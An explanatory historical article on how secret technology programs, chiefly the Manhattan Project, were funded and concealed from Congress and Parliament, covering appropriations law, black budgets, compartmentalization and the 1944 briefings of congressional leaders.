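# How secret technology programs have been hidden from legislatures, from the Manhattan Project to frontier AI

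## How legislatures control spending and what secrecy changes

A secret technology program is a government effort to develop or use a new technology while withholding facts about it from the public, and often from most of the legislators who approve the funding. The best known is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Britain built its own bomb soon afterwards and told Parliament almost nothing about it. The United States later developed spy satellites, stealth aircraft and surveillance systems under varying degrees of secrecy. The subject has come up again with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, because governments now want them for classified work.

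Programs like these are very expensive, and democratic legislatures normally control such spending in several steps. Members grant money for a stated purpose, officials account for what they did with it and answer questions, and auditors check the books afterwards. Secrecy can weaken or remove any of these steps.

### Money for a stated purpose

Congress's control over spending is called the power of the purse. Much of it rests on Article I, section 9, clause 7 of the US Constitution. The clause allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law" and requires the government to publish "from time to time" a "regular Statement and Account" of what it receives and spends.

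An appropriation is usually a law that lets the government spend a stated sum for a stated purpose, but the Constitution requires less. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America, Ltd* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. The first Congresses often voted lump sums with a ceiling and left the rest to the executive's judgment. Congress can therefore choose how precise to be, and a vague grant leaves room for a program that few members have heard of.

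Congress has added stricter rules of its own. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004), sets out the main ones in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004). Agencies may not commit money before Congress provides it, or beyond the amount provided, and they may use it only for its intended purpose. Unless a law permits otherwise, they must also hand over to the Treasury any money they get from elsewhere. Without that last rule, an agency could sell something and run a program on the proceeds without a vote in Congress. The rules grew out of experience. In 1816 and 1817 the politician John C. Calhoun complained of the "great evil" of diverting public funds to other uses, and agencies were still mixing their funds together after the Civil War.

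Congress can also attach conditions to the money, but a case in GAO's book shows that courts may leave their enforcement to Congress. The defense appropriation for 1988 barred fixed-price development contracts above $10 million unless a senior Pentagon official first determined in writing that the risks had fallen far enough for realistic pricing. The same official had to report such contracts to the appropriations committees every quarter. The Navy signed a $34.5 million contract with AT&T for submarine-detecting sonar without the written determination. The work cost AT&T $91 million, and the company sued, arguing that the contract was void. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 2002, holding that enforcing the condition was a job for the committees, which could watch the reports and cut later budgets. Such a condition therefore goes unenforced if the committees are not told about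 the contract.

The courts have also been reluctant to enforce the publication of accounts. In 1967 a taxpayer named William Richardson wrote to the government asking for the accounts that the Constitution requires it to publish. The Treasury sent its standard published statement, which contained no detail on the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), because a 1949 law allowed the agency to account for its spending "solely on the certificate of the Director". Richardson sued. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that he had no standing, or right to bring the case, because every member of the public shared his grievance. The Court did not decide whether the CIA's arrangement violated the constitutional requirement. In practice, Congress largely decides how far the duty to publish accounts extends.

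### Estimates and votes in Britain

Britain has no such clause. The government first asks for money, then the House of Commons grants it and the House of Lords assents. The requests are called estimates, and the headings under which the Commons grants the money are called votes. HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), the official manual, traces the practice to 1689, when Parliament made a standing army legal but paid for it only one year at a time. By 1830 Parliament was also approving all civil spending annually.

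Each estimate includes a description, called an ambit, of the services the department may spend money on. Committees of MPs study the estimates and can question ministers and officials. MPs may propose cuts but not increases, and the Commons debates only a handful of estimates each year. According to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, the bill that turns the estimates into law then passes without debate or amendment at any stage.

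Much of the real scrutiny therefore comes after the money has been spent. The *Exchequer and Audit Departments Act, 1866* required accounts that showed the sums Parliament had granted alongside the sums paid out. Today the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits the accounts, and the Public Accounts Committee of the Commons examines how departments spent the money.

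This system leaves departments some discretion even when nobody intends to hide anything. Parliament votes on broad limits, not on how a department divides the money beneath them. Departments can move funds between headings within a limit without another vote, subject to Treasury rules. (Until reforms in 2011, the Treasury had to approve such moves.) The Commons may therefore never vote separately on a project that fits the ambit and the limit. In the American system, lump-sum appropriations also give agencies discretion. GAO considers executive flexibility and legislative control both necessary, and treats the tension between them as permanent because more of one means less of the other.

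### What secrecy changes

In 1793 Congress allowed the President to account for some of the cost of foreign negotiations by certifying only the amount spent. Defenders of hidden intelligence budgets have cited this as a precedent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977), thought it a poor one because Congress had voted those funds openly and the public knew their size.

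Modern secrecy relies on classification, the official marking of information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance of the right level and a "need to know", which means that someone who already holds the information has judged that the person requires it for an official task. Compartmentalization goes further by dividing secret work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. According to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014), the Manhattan Project set the pattern for later secret programs in how it handled both Congress and its own staff.

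The need-to-know principle is in tension with the power of the purse because it lets the executive decide what legislators may learn about the spending they are supposed to control. Maroni (1989), in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, a briefing for Congress by its research service, described how this worked for special access programs, which have tighter access rules than their classification level alone would require. Members who already had access could recommend a colleague. The Pentagon made the final decision, although by custom it did not refuse a defense committee member when the committee's chairman made the request.

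The black budget is spending whose purpose or amount is classified, and which the government leaves out of the published budget or disguises there. The term is loose and unofficial, and outsiders can only guess at the size. Press accounts that Maroni collected put it at $5.5 billion in 1981 and at between $24 billion and $35 billion in the request for 1990, including some intelligence spending. A classified annex is a secret document that accompanies a budget or defense bill and sets out how agencies are to spend the classified money. Members vote on the public bill and may not have read the annex.

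A government can hide any or all of four things about a program. American military programs of the 1980s provide examples of the first three.

Secrecy can hide a program's existence, purpose, or cost. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117A stealth fighter until November 1988, although the press had been writing for some time about a plane it called the F-19. Unclassified budget books listed an Air Force research program called BERNIE, but readers could learn little about it except that it was secret. The B-2 stealth bomber was an acknowledged program, but its cost stayed secret until the Air Force released an estimate of $516 million per aircraft in December 1988.

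The fourth thing is how well or how safely the work is going. This is probably the easiest to conceal, because a legislature that knows a program's name, purpose and cost may still depend on the program's managers to report that it is late, dangerous or not working.

Notice to the legislature also comes in four degrees: the executive may tell nobody, a few leaders, a committee, or the whole chamber. By Maroni's account, Congress received the last three kinds of notice at once in the late 1980s. Eight people, the chairman and senior minority member of each of four defense committees, could see everything on the Pentagon's special access programs. Other members of those committees attended hearings on them. The rest of Congress generally got nothing on these programs, but every member could ask to read the classified annexes on the intelligence budget.

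Even notice to the whole chamber can leave members poorly informed. Personal staff had no access to the intelligence annexes, so members had to make sense of them without their personal staff's help. Some members also complained that the secrecy around special access programs kept them from debating important questions openly, though every member could still vote on the money.

Governments can vary what they hide separately from whom they tell, as the present British arrangement for MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ shows. HM Treasury's public *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025) gives the three agencies' combined spending that year as £5.2 billion, out of £5.7 billion in their estimate. The division among them is secret. The Comptroller and Auditor General audits each agency's full accounts, which then go to the chair of the Public Accounts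 Committee, while a separate Intelligence and Security Committee examines the agencies' spending, administration and policy. The budget is therefore partly public and partly secret. The later sections distinguish what was hidden from who was told, because "Congress knew" and "Parliament was not told" are usually too crude.

### The arguments for and against

The argument for secrecy is that foreign governments read budgets. An enemy that saw a sudden rise in spending on sonar or lasers could infer which field the Pentagon had chosen, and perhaps that the Pentagon had made a breakthrough. The enemy could then redirect its own research and spies. Pentagon officials made this argument to Congress in the 1980s and added that legislators often fail to see which facts are valuable to an adversary.

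Officials also feared that each additional person who knew a secret could give it away, and the Pentagon thought wider access in Congress would "tempt fate". Part of the worry was that Congress had no uniform procedures for handling classified papers, and officials welcomed the Senate's creation of a security office in 1987. Legislators are not the only risk, though. Congress knew very little about the Manhattan Project, but the project's investigators still handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people. Aftergood judges that most were accidents.

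Defenders of the system also claim that a small group may examine programs more closely. Some of the congressional staff with access told Maroni that they reviewed secret programs much more carefully than ordinary ones. This is plausible, since they had fewer secret programs to review and more reason to worry about them, but one would also expect people with access to say so.

These arguments are strongest for technical details and for programs that an enemy does not suspect, and much weaker for the price of a bomber that everyone knows about. The Pentagon generally accepted that budget figures could be separated from technical secrets, though it held that some figures were sensitive in their own right. In 1986 the top Democrat and the top Republican on the House Armed Services Committee went further, arguing that 70% of the money under special access controls could be declassified without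 harm.

In 1977, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held hearings on whether to publish the total intelligence budget. No witness testified that releasing that one figure would damage national security. The objections were that it might allow comparisons from year to year or lead to pressure for more detail. Most witnesses did not believe that changes in the total would reveal much, because too many things could cause them. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, favored publication, but the committee backed it by only nine votes to eight.

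The first argument against secrecy is that legislators cannot set priorities among items they cannot see. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, concluded in 1976 that most members of Congress were "deceived" about the budgets of other agencies, which the government had inflated to conceal intelligence money. Members who voted for those budgets were approving false figures, which is worse than having the figures withheld.

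Secrecy may also let waste, illegality and error go unnoticed for longer. In 1987 the Defense Investigative Service, the Pentagon agency that inspected contractors' security, reviewed 101 special access programs at 607 contractor sites. According to the House Armed Services Committee, it found that a quarter of the contractors' operations had never been inspected and another quarter had been inspected only once. The committee also reported that a "significant number" of programs were illegitimate or unknown to the people supposed to police them. A Pentagon official called that finding "completely wrong", but the secretary of defense approved 40 of the 42 changes that a review panel then proposed.

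This evidence does not prove that officials use secrecy to cover up failure. A 1985 commission on Pentagon security noted that they could, but documented no real evidence that they had. Another commission generally praised the management of special access programs but conceded that some were badly run. Maroni concluded that outsiders could not verify either side's claims from unclassified information. That leaves outsiders to judge by the programs whose records governments later opened or whose troubles became public anyway, and there is no reason to think those are typical.

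## How the Manhattan Project was divided up and paid for

In late 1944 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, commissioned an internal history that grew to 36 volumes. The Department of Energy has put all of them online as the *Manhattan District History*, although parts of about a third are still classified. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Groves may have wanted the record because he expected people to accuse him later of making bad decisions and wasting money. The project cost about $2.2 billion and at its peak employed more than 120,000 people, few of whom knew they were helping to build a bomb.

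Most of the work took place at three sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs.

### Who knew the purpose

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American rules on nuclear information, traces the secrecy to physicists. In February 1939, about two months after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, asked colleagues to stop publishing on fission. This failed at first, partly because he could not persuade the leading French group to join. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers.

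One of the papers that Americans held back showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This is about the best evidence that the secrecy hurt Germany. The secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist, who noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had classified the field.

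Compartmentalization also came from civilians. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which brought scientists into weapons research from June 1940, adopted it to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. The Army took over the atomic work in June 1942 and tightened the system. Groves, who arrived that September, later testified that he had never dealt with security in the Army.

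Under the rules of Groves's organization, even people with a need to know could have only the information their job required. In a passage of his memoirs reproduced in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his …* (2025), Groves wrote that people understood their own part in the effort, "that and nothing more".

In practice, how much people knew depended on their rank and where they worked. At Los Alamos, top scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. The badge let them attend lectures where J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, discussed progress and unsolved problems. Lower-level workers generally had red or blue badges. Most of the scientists wanted to share everything, while Groves wanted to share as little as possible. Wellerstein's *Documents from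 Restricted Data* includes a memo in which Oppenheimer tried to find a compromise. Los Alamos was therefore fairly open internally, but censors read all its mail, and scientists had to follow elaborate procedures to exchange information with the project's laboratory in Chicago.

The factories were harder to hide because so many people had to build, supply and run them. Managers split up the plants' blueprints so that a person who saw some of them would learn little about the whole. Some equipment orders required suppliers to make the parts in one place and assemble them in another.

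Dividing knowledge in this way could be dangerous. In 1945 the chemist Harold Urey told the Senate about Y-12, an Oak Ridge plant that did the final enrichment of uranium. He said only a chance visit by a Los Alamos scientist alerted the staff that their solutions could start an accidental chain reaction. J. M. Googin disputed this in 1988, saying the staff already knew of the risk and had designed the equipment for it. Later measurements showed that the original design would have been safe, although the visitor did persuade the plant to adopt a wider safety margin.

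Dull names also helped keep the project secret. The Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction branch, customarily named its districts after cities, and the project's first offices were at 270 Broadway in New York, so it became the Manhattan Engineer District. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan, NY* points out that this name also hid the project's purpose. Earlier, the civilian research office had dropped the word "uranium" from the title of its atomic section and called it S-1.

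Wartime censorship made newspapers less likely to print what they heard. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview about how Congress came to fund the bomb, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says the press then worked under far more government censorship than anyone would imagine today. She also doubts that an editor would have run a single-source story about a secret weapon in wartime.

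The cover was far from perfect. The *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943 reported that a government program had greatly stimulated uranium production, but that "most of the facts were buried in War Department secrecy". It added that physics laboratories had used most of the year's supply for research on uranium isotopes. Oppenheimer said after the war that by late 1944 probably every physicist in the country knew what Los Alamos was doing. They had noticed which colleagues had gone there, and they kept quiet out of patriotism. The secret was best kept from people who lacked the training to guess it, including nearly all legislators.

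### Where the money came from

According to *The Manhattan Project*, a government history (Gosling, 2010), Roosevelt worried about finding the funds when he first heard about the possibility of an atomic bomb in October 1939. A committee he had appointed recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, which led to the first outlay, $6,000, in February 1940 (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

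For the next two years the money went through research offices that Roosevelt had approved or created. The first was the NDRC. In June 1941 he placed it under a new Office of Scientific Research and Development, headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush. The work was still mostly laboratory research, which a research office could pay for without drawing much notice.

Building factories required a larger source of money. Roosevelt had approved a role for the Army in October 1941, and Bush arranged the project's transfer to the Army the following year. The Corps of Engineers was an obvious choice because it could build the plants, and Atomic Archive adds that the need for security favored one of the armed forces. We Are The Mighty's *The insane costs of the first atomic bombs* puts the Corps's part of the 1943 budget at $54 million, or 60%, which implies a total of about $90 million.

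The Corps also had a suitable line in the budget, and such lines revealed little. In a 1941 act of Congress, passed before the Army ran the project, the whole entry reads "Engineer Service, Army: For Engineer Service, Army, $61,118,970." It names no building, site or purpose beyond the service itself. Edmondson says officials spent some of the money Congress had granted the Corps on the bomb, though she does not know exactly how they did it.

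It is unclear whether this broke the rule that agencies may spend money only for its intended purpose. Edmondson describes the money as technically meant for other things. But building factories and towns for the Army is the kind of work an engineering account pays for, and Congress had chosen to describe the account in two words. Edmondson knows of no one who challenged the spending afterwards.

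Engineer funds were soon not enough. According to Atomic Archive, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28, 1942, based on a report from Bush that itemized $500 million of costs. The project ended up costing more than four times that much. Much of the later money came from an Army account called "Expediting Production", a phrase that could describe almost any effort to speed up weapons production. In 1944 Congress put $800 million for the project under that heading, and only a few of its members knew why. Edmondson says she would not have noticed the phrase if she had been reporting on the bill.

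*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) confirms the two accounts. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, supervised the Expediting Production money himself. By February 1945 that account was running short, so the department asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department appropriations into it, and the subcommittee did not object. Transfers like this made the money harder to trace, because a legislator who compared the bill with the department's later spending would have found the sums under different headings.

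Some of the figures below are plans and others are running totals, so subtracting one from another does not give exact yearly spending.

| Date | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---:|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | First government outlay |
| 1943 budget | About $90 million | Planned spending, with 60% for the Corps of Engineers |
| December 1942 | $500 million | Costs itemized in Bush's report |
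| 1944 | $800 million | Money granted under "Expediting Production" |
| February 1945 | $1.2 billion | Total spent so far, as officials told the House subcommittee |
| End of 1945 | $1.89 billion | Estimated total by then |
| End of 1946 | $2.19 billion | Total from August 1942, when the Army's spending began |

Spending peaked in mid-1944. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the estimate for the end of 1945, and Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure* gives the total for 1946.

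The Manhattan Project cost a huge amount for a single weapon but was a small part of American war spending. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts the project's cost through August 1945 at $20 billion and the cost of the whole American war at about $3.3 trillion, so the bomb accounted for roughly 0.6% of the total. The country spent more than three times as much on tanks as on the bomb.

The share was higher in the peak year. The war cost about $290 billion in the money of the time, converted back at the rate Brookings uses, or about $72 billion a year if spread evenly over 1942 to 1945. The $800 million granted in 1944 would be about 1.1% of a year's war spending. The War Department, which ran the Army but not the Navy, accounted for only part of that spending, and if it spent half, the project took a little over 2% of its money. This is a rough estimate, but the true share would have to be several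 times larger for the project to stand out in the department's accounts.

### Land, contracts and audits

Most of the money also went on things that looked ordinary. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Oak Ridge accounted for 63% of spending to the end of 1945, Hanford for 21%, and Los Alamos, where the purpose was most obvious, for 4%. About $156 million went on the headquarters and central utilities at Oak Ridge. Atomic Archive compares the Manhattan District to a large construction company because it bought land, signed contracts, built housing and hired subcontractors.

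Officials could therefore account for much of the spending without mentioning a bomb. In February 1945 Patterson recommended showing one persistent congressman a rough list of what the project had spent on land, housing and roads. Such a list could be entirely accurate without revealing what the site was for.

Buying materials was more delicate, since a large order for an unusual substance could reveal the process that needed it. The District spread its orders for raw materials among several suppliers to disguise their use. It also had to compete for scarce goods under the national system of production controls, which Congress had begun to set up in June 1940. The Manhattan District's *Priorities Program*, a volume of the internal history, describes how staff got orders through that system, including by scheduling production at particular manufacturers and chasing orders in person. The District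 could use a priority to show a supplier that an order was urgent without explaining why, but the priority could also attract attention. The *Minerals Yearbook* noted that the unnamed uranium program came ahead of all other mineral purchases.

The General Accounting Office's audits at the time were not designed to examine a project's purpose or value. GAO's *Our 3rd Comptroller General, Lindsay C. Warren* (2016) describes how Warren, its head from 1940, moved it away from being a "voucher-checking agency" and toward full audit reports. An auditor checking vouchers, the papers that support payments, can confirm that a bill for concrete matches a contract and a delivery without learning what the concrete is for or whether the building is worth having. The office was also very busy. Warren told Roosevelt in 1942 that its work had more than doubled in two years. It is unclear how much GAO's staff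 learned about the bomb, but they could have approved the project's payments without learning anything about it.

### Leaks and spies

Besides the more than 1,500 leaks, the project's official history lists more than 1,000 general investigations of suspected subversion, about 200 suspected cases of sabotage and about 100 of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* estimates that, with turnover, around 500,000 people worked on some part of the project, so 1,500 leaks may not be many.

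Agents looking for spies posed as electricians, exterminators, gamblers and contractors, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. The official history praised their skill, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Atom Bomb Espionage* notes that several Soviet agents and sympathizers were later found to have penetrated the project.

The best known of these spies, Klaus Fuchs, was a physicist at Los Alamos. Compartmentalization reduces what a spy can learn from any one job, but it does much less against a spy who, like Fuchs, works on the central problem. The Soviet government thus learned a great deal about the bomb while most members of Congress, which was paying for it, knew nothing. Groves said in an interview (Groves and Freed, 1963) that almost from the start he had wanted to keep the secrets from Russia as well, so he could not blame the leak on having watched only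 the Germans.

### Security, speed or control

Groves also defended compartmentalization as a way to get the work done faster. He told a hearing in 1954 that if he had let the leading scientists into the whole project, "they would never do their own job". He thought they would have found too much to interest them and drifted from one problem to another.

Szilard thought compartmentalization badly slowed the work. He told the Senate in December 1945 that it had kept American scientists from realizing in the fall of 1940 that they could make enough light uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who were free to compare notes, worked this out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard argued that without the delay, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

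Nobody can test that claim, and it assumes that everything after 1940 would have happened earlier. The delay also came before Groves and the Army took over, so it is evidence against the civilians' version of the system. The general point has some support, though. The chairman of the government's uranium committee failed to pass on an early draft of the British findings, and *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* concludes that this and Breit's secretiveness probably caused a significant delay.

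A better documented example from Groves's own period is thermal diffusion, a way to enrich uranium that the Navy had been developing. Groves knew by December 1942 that the Navy had a pilot plant running, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944. According to Szilard, the idea reached Oppenheimer only because at least two scientists deliberately broke the rules, and the project then officially requested information it already had. The thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge cost $15.7 million, less than 1% of the project's total cost, and an Army representative told visiting senators that it had shortened the war by a week. Szilard said that scientists often broke the rules rather than slow down the work. If so, some of the project's speed came from people ignoring compartmentalization.

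The former secretary of the NDRC also came to think that the civilians had probably restricted information sharing too much. Separate programs often had parts in common, and sharing information about those parts would have saved time and labor.

The third possible purpose was control. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's principal deputy, recalled telling the secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that nobody could set up another Manhattan Project in peacetime, partly because it would be impossible to establish the secrecy "essential to avoid interference with any such command". Nichols published this account only in 1987, and it does not prove what Groves intended. Groves said he was following written orders from Roosevelt, and Roosevelt did write to Oppenheimer in June 1943 that he had ordered every precaution to protect the work.

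Still, the motives could coexist. The same rules that kept a chemist from learning about the bomb also kept outsiders from judging whether Groves was building the right plants at a reasonable price. Of the three purposes, the record supports control most strongly, since the Soviet Union got the secrets and the effect on speed was mixed at best. Szilard told the senators that he had found the Army easier to deal with than the NDRC, because the NDRC was afraid of both Congress and the Army, while "the Army is afraid only of Congress".

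## What members of Congress knew about the atomic bomb before Hiroshima

A few congressional leaders knew about the atomic bomb before the United States used it, but accounts differ on whether telling them counts as telling Congress. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry 2010), a study published by a Pentagon agency, says that seven leaders from both parties knew what the project's funding was for. It therefore calls the common claim that Congress knew nothing a myth. *The Prometheus Bomb* (Sullivan 2016) agrees on the basic facts but stresses that officials kept "all but a handful" of members ignorant.

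Some members of House subcommittees knew that the War Department was running an enormous secret project, and eventually learned how much it had cost so far, but officials would not tell them what the project was.

### The Truman Committee

General Groves held that nobody should learn about the project "solely by virtue of his commission or official position", and he applied this rule to members of Congress. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, the rule was workable as long as the War Department could pay for the bomb with money Congress had already granted, because officials had no new request to explain.

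Senator Harry Truman of Missouri chaired a committee that investigated waste in the war effort. The committee decided to visit the installation at Pasco, Washington, near the Hanford plutonium works. The War Department refused, as Patterson later reminded Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who had corresponded with the committee about it. In an interview with Statecraft, Catie Edmondson, a reporter who studied how Congress funded the bomb, summarized Stimson's message to Truman as "Trust us on this one, Harry". Truman agreed to leave the matter until after the war.

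The refusal became partly public. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington State. A Spokane newspaper ran the item the same day, and the wire services picked it up before the Office of Censorship got it withdrawn. At almost the same time, several Tennessee newspapers printed a remark by the head of the state's draft service that the Clinton Engineer Works, the Army's name for the Oak Ridge site, was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The censors got that story withdrawn too, but an attentive member of Congress from either state could have known that a very large project was under way.

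Truman's committee could have checked whether contractors were overcharging or the Army was paying too much for land without understanding nuclear physics, but Stimson persuaded Truman to give up those questions along with the secret ones. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but by Pry's account he did not know about the project until Stimson briefed him as president, after Roosevelt died in April.

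### The briefings of 1944

By early 1944 the project was too expensive to run on existing funds, and Congress would have to grant new money. The project's leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945, which began in July 1944. They consulted Roosevelt, who told Stimson, Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to brief the leaders of both parties.

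On February 18 the three men briefed Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, John McCormack, the majority leader, and Joseph Martin, the minority leader, in Rayburn's office. Stimson went through the project's history, its cost so far and its probable final cost. Bush explained the science and how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall described how it fitted into plans for winning the war. The briefing was fairly full, covering the program's existence, purpose and cost, three of the things a government may want to hide.

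The congressmen agreed without reservation. According to Groves, whose account Pry quotes, they also said that the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation. The War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the bill it had put the requests, and he would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the committee that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and Marshall and that "these items should not be questioned". Bush found the meeting "most reassuring".

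Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators in June: Alben Barkley, the majority leader; Wallace White, the minority leader; and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the chairman and senior minority member of the military appropriations subcommittee. To Stimson's great disappointment, Marshall, whose presence had made a strong impression on the House leaders, was away. General George Richards, the War Department's budget officer, took his place. The senators promised to help, to keep silent and to prevent any public discussion of what the money was for.

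Officials and leaders put as little as possible on paper. Edmondson found that one senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. The secret still nearly got out. Rayburn later told a historian that he had noticed one of the seven looking guilty while talking to a reporter. Rayburn took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter wrote nothing about it.

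The arrangement also worked on the floor. Edmondson read the House and Senate debates on the 1944 military spending bill and found that nobody asked about the item that contained the bomb money. One senator objected to a provision he considered unrelated to military spending. She could not tell whether the leaders had prevented questions beforehand or nobody had noticed the item.

Accounts of these events differ on both the amount of money and the number of members. The $600 million was a minimum estimate of the project's needs, made before the briefings, and the $800 million that Edmondson reports is what Congress then authorized, so the two figures do not conflict. No source seems to explain how the amount rose from $600 million to $800 million.

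Statecraft's introduction to its interview with Edmondson gives the number of legislators who knew as eight, while Edmondson says "seven or eight". The National Counterintelligence Center and Pry list the same seven names, three from the House and four from the Senate, and Stimson also recalled meeting four senators. Since no source names an eighth, seven of the 531 members of Congress is the better figure for the formal briefings of 1944, but it is too low as a count of everyone who had heard that the project existed.

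### Patterson's memorandum

Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described that wider group in a memorandum to Stimson on February 25, 1945. He called it "a constant problem" to get the money from Congress while keeping the project secret. When the department asked for new appropriations, he and Marshall had testified to the House subcommittee on military appropriations in closed session and off the record. They had mentioned the project "in a general way" and said it was the reason the requests under two broad Army accounts were so large.

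Two weeks before writing the memorandum, Patterson had disclosed more to a second House subcommittee, on deficiencies, when he asked it to let him transfer money for the project. He and Richards told the members that the project was "of the most secret character", that the President had directed it and that it was very important to winning the war. When the members asked about cost, the officials said the department had spent $1.2 billion, but they declined to answer several other questions.

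So these members knew that the program existed and how much it cost, but not what it was for. One might expect the reverse, since officials often hide the cost of secret weapons programs. Not knowing the purpose made it hard for these legislators to judge whether $1.2 billion was a reasonable amount to spend.

Members were also hearing about the project from constituents, who passed on rumors of great waste and expensive housing. Patterson pointed out that the project had trouble recruiting enough workers and had "an air of mystery about it". He reported "a growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over its size and cost, and because members could learn nothing official about its nature.

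Senate appropriations aides later said that the bomb was never mentioned. Their statement and Patterson's could both be true. Patterson was describing House subcommittees, and even there he and Marshall spoke of a secret project without saying that it was a bomb. The two Senate appropriators who knew about the bomb had learned of it at a private meeting, and at least one of the senators there had orders not to tell his staff. Off-the-record testimony would also have left no transcript for the aides to check. Their statement is good evidence of what the Senate committee discussed openly, but weak evidence of what its senior members knew.

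In 1947, Senator Millard Tydings recalled that Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and requested that it not ask what the money was for. Tydings said the committee asked in reply whether a billion would be enough. He was giving the gist and may have embellished the story, but even in his version, Marshall told the committee that there was a secret without saying what it was.

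### Albert Engel

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House military appropriations subcommittee, was the most persistent of the restless members. He traveled at his own expense to look for waste at military sites around the country. He became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in or say why. The War Department had talked him out of a visit about a year before Patterson wrote his memorandum.

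Engel tried again in February 1945, starting with a letter to Stimson. On February 24 Patterson and Groves met him in the office of John Taber, a New York Republican on the deficiencies subcommittee. Richard Wigglesworth, another subcommittee member, was also there. In the National Counterintelligence Center's account, Engel visited Patterson instead, but Patterson wrote his own account the next day and is more likely to be right. Patterson told Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. He described the project as the department's most secret and most important, and said he did not know its nature himself. He vouched for it by citing the people behind it, including Bush, and the quality of the companies doing the work.

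Engel said that as a member of the Appropriations Committee he had a duty to find out why the War Department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly, suggested as a compromise that Patterson show Engel roughly how much the department had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plants. Engel indicated that this might satisfy him, but he still wanted to see the Tennessee site.

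The deficiencies subcommittee's report was due for debate in the House on Wednesday, so Patterson told Stimson that they had to decide about the figures by Tuesday night. He thought the figures would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves recalled the department's alarm when Engel threatened to make a speech about "this terrific waste" if he could not see Oak Ridge. Groves and Stimson spent what Groves thought was a whole afternoon drafting a letter to deal with the threat. When Stimson's aide Harvey Bundy suggested different wording, Stimson lost his temper and ordered him out of the room. Groves said the letter "worked beautifully".

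The official history suggests that persuading Engel took more than a letter. Rayburn was away, so Stimson turned to Taber, and they met with Engel together. Engel agreed not to object to the money on the House floor only after they promised him a visit to some of the project's "outside installations".

Engel did not know what the project was for, and he could not have defeated the appropriation alone. But he could talk about the project in public, which was what Patterson most wanted to prevent. This gave him more bargaining power than his vote did, and he used it to get something the War Department had refused Truman's whole committee.

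### The visit to Oak Ridge

Officials concluded that more members would soon ask questions. Patterson had already proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the two main sites. Roosevelt approved a plan for a delegation from each chamber. On April 10 Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen". Stimson had never been there, and he told Groves he wanted to go before the visitors did so that he would not have to admit this to them.

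Stimson and Groves had an appointment with Rayburn on April 13 to arrange the tour, but Roosevelt died the day before. Truman, who had sought information about the project as a senator, approved the tour as president. In May, five members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge: Chairman Clarence Cannon, George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. Groves and Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, guided them. No comparable group of senators saw the project until after Japan's surrender, when a delegation toured Hanford.

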